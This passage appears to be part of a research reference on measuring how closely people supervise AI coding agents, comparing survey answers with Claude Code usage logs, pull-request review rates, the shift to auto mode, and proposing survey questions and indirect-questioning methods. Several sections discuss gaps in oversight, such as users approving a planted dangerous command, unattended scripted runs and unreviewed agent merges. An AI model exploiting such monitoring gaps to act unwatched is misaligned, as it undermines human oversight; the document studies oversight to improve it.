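Even if all of these developers answered accurately, a survey would find that 10% of them bypass prompts, while the logs would show that prompts were bypassed in 25% of sessions (300 of 1,200).

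The 97% approval rate has yet another base, the 18,000 prompts shown to the 90 developers who still see them. If each of them refuses six prompts out of 200, the approval rate is 97%. If asked about their habits, these 90 would correctly say that they approve the agent's actions one by one. The prompt log has no data on the ten people who supervise least.

The same arithmetic shows how much busier the bypassing users must be, for any share of people, to produce 25% of sessions.

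| Share of people who always bypass | Sessions they must run, compared with others |
|---|---|
| 6% (as many as chose "Mostly" in Stack Overflow's poll) | 5.2 times as many |
| 10% | 3 times as many |
| 21% ("Often" and "Mostly" together) | 1.25 times as many |
| 25% | The same number |

Heavy users count for more in session logs than in surveys. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions an engineer at the software company Gusto who has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, and a survey would count him only once.

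Few people always or never use one setting. The logs would also show 25% if every developer bypassed prompts in one session out of four, perhaps for throwaway experiments. That can't be true of every developer, because only 62% of users have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again", but the published figures don't give a useful minimum for the share who bypass prompts.

Interruption rates also need converting from turns to sessions or days, because 5% of turns may sound like less supervision than it is. If a session has four turns and interruptions fall at random, about 19% of sessions would contain at least one interruption at that rate, and about 31% would at 9% of turns. Someone who runs five sessions a day would stop the agent about once a day at the lower rate. They might call that "occasionally" or "frequently", words that appear under different answers in Stack Overflow's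 explanations.

### The difference that remains

After conversion, people's settings broadly match their survey answers. The 21% who let agents work on simple and complex tasks alike would each have to run only slightly more sessions than other people to account for all the bypassed sessions. The share of sessions without prompts is certainly higher than 25%, because it also includes sessions with auto mode or broad allow rules. If the true share were 40%, each person in the 21% would have to run two and a half times as many sessions as other people, which is still believable.

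In Stack Overflow's poll, 36% chose "Never", the strictest answer. The usage logs are consistent with that many people telling the truth about their settings, since 38% of Claude Code users have neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again". The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the groups differ.

The conversion can't explain how little attention people seem to pay when they approve an action. The 60% who chose "Never" or "Rarely" were saying that they check all or most of the agent's work. In Anthropic's experiment, six out of seven testers approved a dangerous command that they could have caught by reading it. If developers are equally inattentive in their own work, many of the 60% do perform the checks they reported, but those checks catch little.

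They may not be equally inattentive, because a developer working on her own company's code has more to lose than a paid tester and knows which commands are normal there. Claude Code's users also include people in finance, design and management, whom a developer survey mostly misses, and many of Stack Overflow's respondents use other agents. Attributing any of the difference to misreporting would require asking people how they supervise their agents and then checking the same people's logs. No such study has turned up.

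### Monitoring or clicking through

Anthropic believes experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving its steps, which would explain why auto-approve and interruptions both increase with experience. It concluded in February that good oversight means being in a position to intervene rather than approving every action, and advised against rules that require such approval.

Greater use of auto-approve probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions. Someone who sees a prompt can stop the agent by refusing it, while someone on auto-approve can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more attentive. But if people interrupted at one fixed rate when approving by hand and at another when auto-approving, and only the share of auto-approved sessions changed, from 20% to 40%, they would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manually approved sessions and 21%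 in auto-approved ones for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, which seems implausible. Experienced users probably do interrupt more within the same kind of session, although, as Anthropic points out, they may also be attempting harder tasks that need more correction.

An article by the technology news site The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, presents the same numbers as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The numbers also fit the description that these users intervene more, since the interruption rate nearly doubles, though 91% of turns still go ahead without an interruption.

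*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent records for part of this. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with agents. About 69% of the data come from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes, roughly matching Anthropic's findings. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate Anthropic found for new users, and this rate hardly changed over time.

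Baumann and colleagues also found that after about 46% of the agent's turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model labelled the messages, so the exact figure is uncertain. It is still the best evidence in any of these logs that people look at results, since a user who replies that the shop still shows the wrong delivery date must have looked at the shop. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months, so this group handed over more of the writing but kept raising problems.

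This fits Anthropic's February reading better than the view that people have stopped paying attention. The main reason to doubt that reading is the planted command. If attention fades within 50 prompts when users must answer each one, it could fade at least as fast when the agent's steps scroll past. Nobody has planted a dangerous action in an auto-approved session to see whether the person watching interrupts. The evidence so far supports the claim that many users react to bad results, but much less is known about whether they notice bad actions in time to stop them.

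### What the logs leave out

The 97% and the 25% apply to Claude Code and not to coding agents in general, because Codex, Copilot and Cursor have different prompts, different defaults and partly different users. Baumann and colleagues include other agents, but their data comes only from people willing to publish their sessions, whom they describe as early adopters. These people could also supervise more carefully because they know strangers may read their sessions.

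The usage-log figures mostly describe interactive sessions. Anthropic left non-interactive use, such as agents that scripts start automatically, out of its study of 400,000 sessions, but says it is "a substantial share of activity". Those runs are the most likely to have nobody watching, so the logs have the least data on the sessions that matter most for estimating unattended work.

Logs also don't show whether anyone was watching. A developer might start a session in bypass mode, follow every step on the screen and not interrupt because nothing goes wrong. She and a colleague might then read every changed line. Claude Code's log would show a bypassed session with no approvals and no interruptions, just as it would if she had left the agent unattended. She may also have been working in a virtual machine, where Anthropic's advice permits bypass mode.

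Anthropic wrote the August post to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, and every comparison in it favours auto mode. For example, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so people who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but those users chose their own mode too.

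Anthropic also benefits when people let its agents run for longer. That doesn't make its counts wrong, and one of them, that users approve 97% of prompts, is unflattering to a company that relied on those prompts. But Anthropic chose which figures to publish, and it didn't include the one that would help most here, the share of people who regularly use bypass mode.

### Human review of agents' pull requests

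Public code projects keep a record that is independent of the agent's maker. Most are on GitHub, where other people can comment on a pull request or review it before somebody merges it. Several research groups have counted how often people review agents' pull requests.

Most of these studies use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. Only 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark), come with records of comments and reviews. According to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people who review many agent pull requests, these date from January to July 2025, so they are older than most of the surveys. Projects with that many stars also tend to have several contributors, and most hobbyists' work is in the other 96% of the pull requests, which lack these records.

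Researchers have found very different review rates, mainly because "reviewed" has several meanings.

| Source | Pull requests | What counts as human review | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents, 2025 | At least one review by a person | 16% |
| Gao and colleagues | 32,361 of almost the same set, those already closed | A comment or review by a person other than the author | 44% |
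| Amplifying | 230 by agents and merged, May–June 2026 | A reviewer who is neither the author nor a bot | 56% |

The 16% comes from the counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no review and that AI reviewers alone had handled most of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) also counted comments, and its groups add up to 44% of nearly the same pull requests.

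Neither number is evidence of neglect without a baseline. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that humans reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "looks good to me", so even a human review may involve very little reading.

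Gao and colleagues' results show how much depends on whose name is on the pull request. Among merged ones, they found no outside comment or review on:

- 2% of those that an agent opened from its own bot account
- 79% of those that a person opened after working with an agent
- 20% of those that a person opened without an agent

The gap between 2% and 79% is probably a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code. Anything a developer writes on a pull request counts if a bot opened it for her, but none of her checking counts if she opened it herself, because she is then the author. A project's maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents for easy changes, which need less discussion. That may be right, but their data don't include task difficulty.

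Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives newer figures, from a site that tracks agents' public activity. Of 230 merged pull requests from projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, 44% had no human reviewer other than the author. Amplifying reports rates from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, but the sample is divided among six agents, so most of these rates are based on a few dozen pull requests each. Amplifying also says that a high merge rate with a low review rate means that the agent merges its own work. The figures can't establish that, because a pull request also counts as unreviewed when a developer reads her agent's change line by line and then merges it herself.

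The definition does not work for solo projects, because someone who maintains a program alone has no second person to ask for a review. Her review rate is zero however careful she is. The delivery-date fix from the start of this report would count as unreviewed if the developer were the shop's only programmer, even if she had tested it with a Sunday order. Amplifying's threshold removes many such projects, though a GitHub organisation can also consist of one person.

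Pull requests and surveys therefore measure different things. Sonar asked developers whether they themselves always check AI code before committing it, while pull requests show whether somebody else looked at it. If every developer on a team checked her own code but nobody checked anyone else's, the team would score 100% on Sonar's question and 0% on pull request review.

The record may also be getting less useful as AI reviewers spread, because a person who reads the AI reviewer's summary and then merges leaves less trace than one who comments. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

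### After auto mode became the default

Auto mode was optional when Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Users who had never set a mode got a notice and moved over automatically. Those who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. By late November auto mode was also the default on enterprise plans, except, according to the documentation, for organisations under the configuration for American health-privacy law.

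Before August, a session without permission prompts meant that somebody had turned them off at least once. Since then, it may mean only that somebody installed Claude Code. Manual mode is now the more informative setting, because a person still using it has usually chosen it or works for a company that has.

Approval rates are no longer comparable either. Suppose users approved 970 of 1,000 prompts in July, and that from August auto mode handles 900 of those prompts, all routine commands that nobody would have refused. Users now see only the other 100 and still refuse 30, so the approval rate falls from 97% to 70%. They would seem ten times as strict, although their decisions were the same. The rate could also stay high if the people who keep Manual mode are mostly those who click through prompts without minding them. Future figures will need to include the number of prompts as well as the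 share approved.

Bypass mode will probably become less common as people move to auto mode. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were moving towards bypassing them altogether. Auto mode's classifier has blocked an action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Switching from bypass mode to auto mode adds this automated check but no human supervision, so a fall in bypass mode's 25% share wouldn't mean that more people are watching their agents.

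Turn lengths will shift for a similar reason. According to the documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Each question ends a turn, so turns should get longer even if users don't change how they work. Accepting a plan can now also turn on auto mode, because the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". A developer who reads every plan closely and picks that option approves the work beforehand but gives up approving its steps.

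Survey answers will change too. If Stack Overflow repeats its April question, more people may say they let agents work without intervening, and the change of default could account for much of the rise. Codex, like Claude Code, has an automatic mode, and OpenAI says that sessions using its automatic review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions in manual approval mode.

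The mode recorded in a log can mislead readers about whether a person supervised the session. Claude Code sessions started by a script, with nobody at the keyboard, now begin in Manual mode unless someone has set another. Claude Code then refuses any action that would need approval, unless a rule or a program has approved it in advance. A log would list such a session under the same mode as one in which a developer approves every command by hand.

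## Writing survey questions that measure supervision

Logs can't show whether anyone was at the screen, so researchers still have to ask people. They can get better answers by asking about one recent piece of work instead of general habits, and by asking separate questions about approval, watching, stopping and review.

### Finding out who has used an agent

People understand the word "agent" in different ways, so the first question works better if it leaves the word out and lists actions instead. It can ask whether, this week, an AI tool has changed files, run commands, sent messages or bought something for the respondent. Anyone who ticks at least one has used an agent, whether or not they approved the action first. Someone whose chatbot only searched the web and wrote a reply ticks nothing. A respondent with a nightly script that emails a model's summary to their team might tick "sent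 messages", so the help text should tell respondents to leave out programs that only ask an AI model for text.

Some people can't easily say whether they are professionals. In the forum thread *Your Python. Your Voice. Join the Python Developers Survey 2026!* (2026), one Python user complained that a mandatory question still had no clear answer for people whose work doesn't fit neatly under "professional", although this had come up the year before. Many owners of personal agents have the same problem. Organisers can instead ask what the agent's last run was for, and offer "both work and my own purposes" as an answer.

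### Asking about the last run

People describe one recent task more accurately than their average behaviour. To measure the size of code changes, DORA already asks developers to think of the most recent change to their main application and say roughly how many lines it altered.

Questions about supervising agents should ask about a whole run, which can mean everything an agent did on one job, from the first request or scheduled start until it finished or somebody stopped it. Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, so a question about the last turn would mostly cover moments when the user had no time to look away.

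Asking each person about only their last session measures how common a behavior is among people rather than across sessions. In the earlier example of 100 developers, this question would show that 10% bypassed prompts, although prompts were bypassed in a quarter of all sessions. If the survey also asks how many sessions each person had, analysts can weight each answer by that number to calculate the share of sessions.

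Short runs can still be overrepresented, because a developer who starts twenty small jobs during the day and one long job at bedtime will usually have a small one to report. Surveys should therefore ask a separate question about night-time work over the past seven days. That period is short enough to remember and covers both a weekend and a working week. People who use an agent once a month will often have nothing to report for that period, so organisers should report the result as use in the past week.

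### Ten proposed questions

The questions proposed below are original to this reference and untested. Questions 2 to 7 are for people who ticked an action in question 1, and "the last run" means the most recent one that has ended. Questions 8 to 10 go to everyone, because someone who has lost interest in a personal agent may still have it running. Background questions can follow on the purpose of the last run, the respondent's job and country, and how they found the survey.

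| | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the past 7 days, has an AI tool done any of these things for you, whether or not you approved it first? Tick all that apply. | Changed or deleted files; ran commands or programs; sent, posted or deleted messages; booked or bought something; changed settings or controlled a device; none of these; don't know |
| 2 | About how many runs did your agents have in the past 7 days? | 1; 2–5; 6–20; 21–100; more than 100; don't know |
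| 3 | In the last run, what happened before the agent acted? Tick all that apply. | I approved actions one at a time; I accepted a plan; an automated check decided; a rule or setting let actions through; don't know |
| 4 | What was the longest stretch of that run when nobody was watching? | None; under 5 minutes; 5–30 minutes; 30 minutes to 2 hours; 2–8 hours; over 8 hours; don't know |
| 5 | From where you were for most of that run, how could you have stopped the agent? | On the screen in front of me; from a phone or another device; only by going back to the computer; I don't know how |
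| 6 | What have you checked since the run ended? Tick all that apply. | Nothing yet; the agent's summary; some of the changes or messages; all of them; whether the result works, by trying it; the results of automated tests; another AI model's review; another person's review |
| 7 | Please look up the permission setting that was active and copy its name here. How did it get there? | Text box, then: I chose it; it came that way; my employer set it; I couldn't find it |
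| 8 | In the past 7 days, did an agent of yours work while you were asleep? | Yes, on a job I had started; yes, it started by itself; no; don't know; I have no agent that could (end here) |
| 9 | When did you last open your agent's log, not counting its own summaries? | In the past 24 hours; past 7 days; past month; longer ago; never; I don't know where it is; it keeps no log |
| 10 | If your agent did something wrong tonight, who or what would notice first? | I would, from the log; I would, from an alert; I would, by running into the damage; someone else I live or work with; a person or company the agent dealt with; probably nobody; don't know |

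Question 6 lists "Nothing yet" first so that it looks like an ordinary answer. That option also covers a developer who reviews code the next morning, so she doesn't have to choose between "always" and "never". Question 7 comes after question 3 because looking up the setting might change what people remember about approving.

Questions 5 and 10 are the weakest because they are hypothetical, and an owner whose agent has never had a fault can only guess who would notice one. It would be better to ask owners whose agents have had faults how they found out about the last one, but early on there may be too few of these owners to analyse.

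Setting three older questions beside their replacements shows what the changes are for.

| Older wording | Replacement | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" (Stack Overflow, 2025 and April 2026) | Question 1 | A developer who approves every edit now counts as a user, and so does someone who runs an agent only at home. |
| "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" (Stack Overflow, April 2026) | Questions 3 and 4 | Approving and watching get separate answers, and minutes and hours replace "long periods". |
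| "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (Sonar, October 2025) | Question 6 | One lapse no longer changes the answer, skimming and reading every line are different answers, and review after a commit counts. |

The replacements turn one question that everybody answers in ten seconds into two or three, and bored respondents leave. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, warns that people who put in minimal effort give unreliable answers and advises keeping surveys short. An organiser with room for only three of the ten questions should probably keep 1, 4 and 6.

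### Checking answers against settings and logs

Question 7 by itself provides a small check on respondents' accuracy. A respondent who reports approving every action but pastes the name of bypass mode has probably made a mistake, though she may have changed the setting since. The question should collect only the setting's name, because a whole settings file can reveal project names and passwords.

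A better check would link survey answers to usage logs, with each respondent's consent. An independent organiser could do it like this:

1. Respondents finish the questionnaire before they hear about logs, so that the prospect of a check doesn't change their answers.
2. The organiser invites them to run a small open-source program that reads the agent's records on their own computer. It counts the week's runs under each setting, the prompts approved and refused, and the interruptions.
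3. The program displays the counts, and the respondent decides whether to send them. Code, file names and messages stay on the computer.
4. A random code joins the counts to the survey answers. The organiser keeps no names with them.
5. The organiser publishes how many people agreed and how their survey answers differed from everyone else's.

The linked answers give error rates, which analysts can use to correct the whole survey. Suppose 9.5% of respondents say they ran an agent with prompts off. Among respondents who share logs, 95% of those who had done this reported it, but so did 5% of those who hadn't. If *x* is the true share, then 0.95*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.095, and *x* is 5%, about half the reported share.

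The correction is sensitive to small errors when a habit is rare. If the logs had shown 3% false reports instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 7%. People with something to hide are also less likely to send their logs, and many employees would need permission, so the measured error rates may be too low. Still, linking a few hundred respondents to their logs would show whether people describe their settings correctly. Questions 4 and 6 would remain mostly unchecked because they ask about watching and reading.

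### Randomised response

Some developers may not want to admit that they accepted an agent's work without looking at it. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, which uses chance to hide each person's true answer. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of it half a century later.

EGAP describes a version that researchers used in Nigeria to ask people whether they knew any militants. Each person rolled a die out of the interviewer's sight. Someone who rolled a 1 had to say no, someone who rolled a 6 had to say yes, and everyone else answered truthfully. The interviewer therefore couldn't tell whether a person said yes because it was true or because they had rolled a 6.

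Suppose 1,000 developers answer a question about unread work this way and 35% say yes. The die forces about 16.7% of them to say yes, which leaves 18.3 percentage points from the two-thirds who answered truthfully. Dividing 18.3 by 66.7 gives 27.5%, the estimated share of developers who accepted work unread.

The disguise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of 27.5%, the standard error (the typical error from chance) would be about 1.4 points for a direct question. With the die it is about 2.3 points, because only two-thirds of the answers are informative. Getting back to 1.4 would take about 2,600 respondents. With 1,000, the die is worth using only if direct answers would understate the true share by more than about 1.8 points, assuming that the die makes everyone honest.

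That assumption held up poorly in the most direct test. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited 6,505 Americans online to play a dice game in which they could cheat to win $2. In one version, players predicted a roll in their heads and then reported whether they had been right, so the researchers could only estimate cheating from how far the share of reported wins exceeded one in six. In the other, players won by rolling a six, and the computer recorded the roll. The researchers then asked players whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect methods.

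Forced answers of the kind used in Nigeria produced as much misreporting as direct questions did, and so did a second indirect method. A third, the crosswise model, asks respondents only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. It led more cheats to admit cheating, but it also made more honest players appear to be cheats. Höglinger and Jann conclude that none of the indirect methods worked better than asking directly.

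People may also refuse to give the answer the die requires. If a quarter of those who roll a 6 won't say yes, the 35% yes rate in the example drops to about 31%, and the estimate falls from 27.5% to about 21%. With the crosswise model, careless answers raise the estimate for rare habits, because someone who answers at random counts on average as half a yes. If 6% of developers leave agents alone for long periods and one respondent in ten answers at random, the estimate is 10.4%.

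Höglinger and Jann cite an older review of studies done mostly face to face or on paper. It found randomised response more accurate than direct questions on average, though results varied widely. They report that newer online studies are less encouraging, and an online survey of developers is more like these newer studies.

### List experiments

A list experiment measures a sensitive habit without asking anyone about it directly. The organiser randomly divides respondents into two groups, shows each a list, and asks only how many items apply to them. The lists are identical except that one has an extra item, the sensitive habit. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so any difference between their average counts comes from that item.

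In a study of racial attitudes that EGAP uses as its example, Americans heard a list of things that might upset them, such as a higher petrol tax, and one group's list also included a Black family moving in next door. The average number of things that upset people was 1.95 without that item and 2.37 with it. The difference, 0.42, suggests that a Black family moving in next door would upset 42% of respondents.

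In a survey about agents, the harmless items could be using an agent on a phone, having an agent write a test, and switching from one agent to another in the past month. The extra item would be "I accepted an agent's work without looking at it". If respondents counted an average of 1.40 items on the list without it and 1.68 on the list with it, about 28% of developers would have accepted work this way.

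The protection fails for people at the extremes. As EGAP points out, someone who counts four out of four has admitted to every item, so she may report three. Organisers therefore need a set of harmless items that few people would tick in full. The simple difference in means is also an inefficient way to learn which kinds of people have the habit. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) proposes other estimators to address this.

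The noise in list experiments is a bigger obstacle. If 1,000 respondents split into two groups of 500 and the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points. That is four times the standard error of the direct question, so matching its precision would take about 16,000 people. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, a meta-analysis of 30 years of list experiments, treat the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between this noise and the bias of direct answers. They found that list results varied widely by topic, and that on prejudice the lists differed from direct answers in the unexpected direction.

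Researchers usually assume that a higher estimate of an embarrassing habit is more accurate. Höglinger and Jann note that this fails when different groups feel opposite pressures, as men and women do when reporting their number of sexual partners. Surveys of supervision may have the same problem. A developer at a bank may hide how often they approve an agent's work without reading it, while one whose chief executive wants everyone to use AI may exaggerate it.

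Most organisers should therefore ask directly, on an anonymous web form, and spend their effort on shared logs. A survey with tens of thousands of respondents could also use one of the indirect methods with a random few thousand of them and publish both results.

### Reaching hobbyists

Hobbyists who run agents at home are scattered, and the ones who post in enthusiast forums are probably the keenest. Questions 1 and 8 are short enough for a research institute to add to a general household survey with a random sample. If, hypothetically, 2% of adults had a personal agent, a survey of 10,000 people would find about 200 owners. The margin of error would be about 7 points, too large for much detail, but the answers would show how often ordinary owners run agents and what they run them for. Organisers of a larger volunteer survey could then weight their respondents to match those results.

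GitHub's (2017) survey of people who use and build open-source software is a model for sampling within a community. It gathered 5,500 randomly sampled respondents from more than 3,800 projects on its site. It also recruited over 500 people from communities on other platforms without random sampling, and kept them separate in its results. An organiser could sample in the same way from projects that owners of personal agents visit, such as add-ons for home automation, but might miss owners who installed an agent by following a video and never visited a project page.

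Volunteers can also come from electronics shops, local computer clubs and newsletters about running software at home. Each source should have its own link so that results can be compared by source. State of JS (2025), a survey of JavaScript programmers, uses web referral data, tracked links and each person's own answer to work out how they found the survey. If 40% of owners from a fan forum had agents working overnight but 15% of a computer club's members did, readers would know that neither figure describes owners in general.

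The invitation needs neutral wording too. For the April poll, Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) asked readers whether they were "still" in the loop or had moved on to overseeing a bot that does the driving. It also mentioned research finding that agents and humans together often test code better than humans alone. Readers may have concluded that hands-on supervision was old-fashioned just before being asked about it. An invitation such as "Tell us about the last job you gave an AI tool" would reveal less about what the organiser expects.

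### Testing, publishing and repeating the questions

Before launch, a dozen or so interviews can show how people understand the questions. The group should include someone who only uses ChatGPT, a developer who approves every edit, an owner of a personal agent and a programmer at a company with strict rules. Each answers the questionnaire aloud, then says what they think "agent" covers and whether it includes code completion, a chatbot that searches the web and a nightly script. The interviewer also watches them look up their permission setting. If several can't find it, question 7 needs instructions for each product. If two people with the same habits choose different answers, the question needs rewording.

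Stack Overflow now has a public repository with the questions for its annual survey, their order and the rules for who sees each one. Anyone can suggest a change in plain English, though the company makes the final decision. The rules matter as much as the wording. Stack Overflow didn't publish them for its April poll, so readers have to work out from the percentages whether people who don't use agents answered the question on intervention.

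Publishing individual responses also matters, because readers can then compare each person's answers on trust with their answers on checking, which Sonar's published percentages don't allow. Stack Overflow lists a file of individual responses for every year from 2011 to 2025, under a licence that allows reuse, and JetBrains (2025) offers anonymised responses to more than 500 questions. Organisers should first remove free text and rare combinations of job and country, because a hobbyist's answers about an unwatched agent with access to her email could help a thief who recognised her.

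A question's wording has to stay the same across surveys to measure a trend. GitHub designed its open-source survey so that it could repeat questions years later, and it added new questions on AI without replacing the old ones. Stack Overflow gives each question in its repository an identifier, which it freezes once a survey has used it. A substantially different question is supposed to get a new identifier, which makes it harder to accidentally chart two different questions as one trend.

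When a question has to change, the organiser can give the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half for one year. If 40% say yes to the old question and 55% to the new one, the wording accounts for the 15-point difference. If 60% say yes to the new question a year later, the rise is 5 points, not the 20 points found by comparing it with the old question. With 7,000 answers to each version, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be less than two points.

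The survey should also go out in the same weeks and through the same channels each year, with a record of each product's default settings at the time. The second half of question 7 separates people who chose their setting from those who got it by default.
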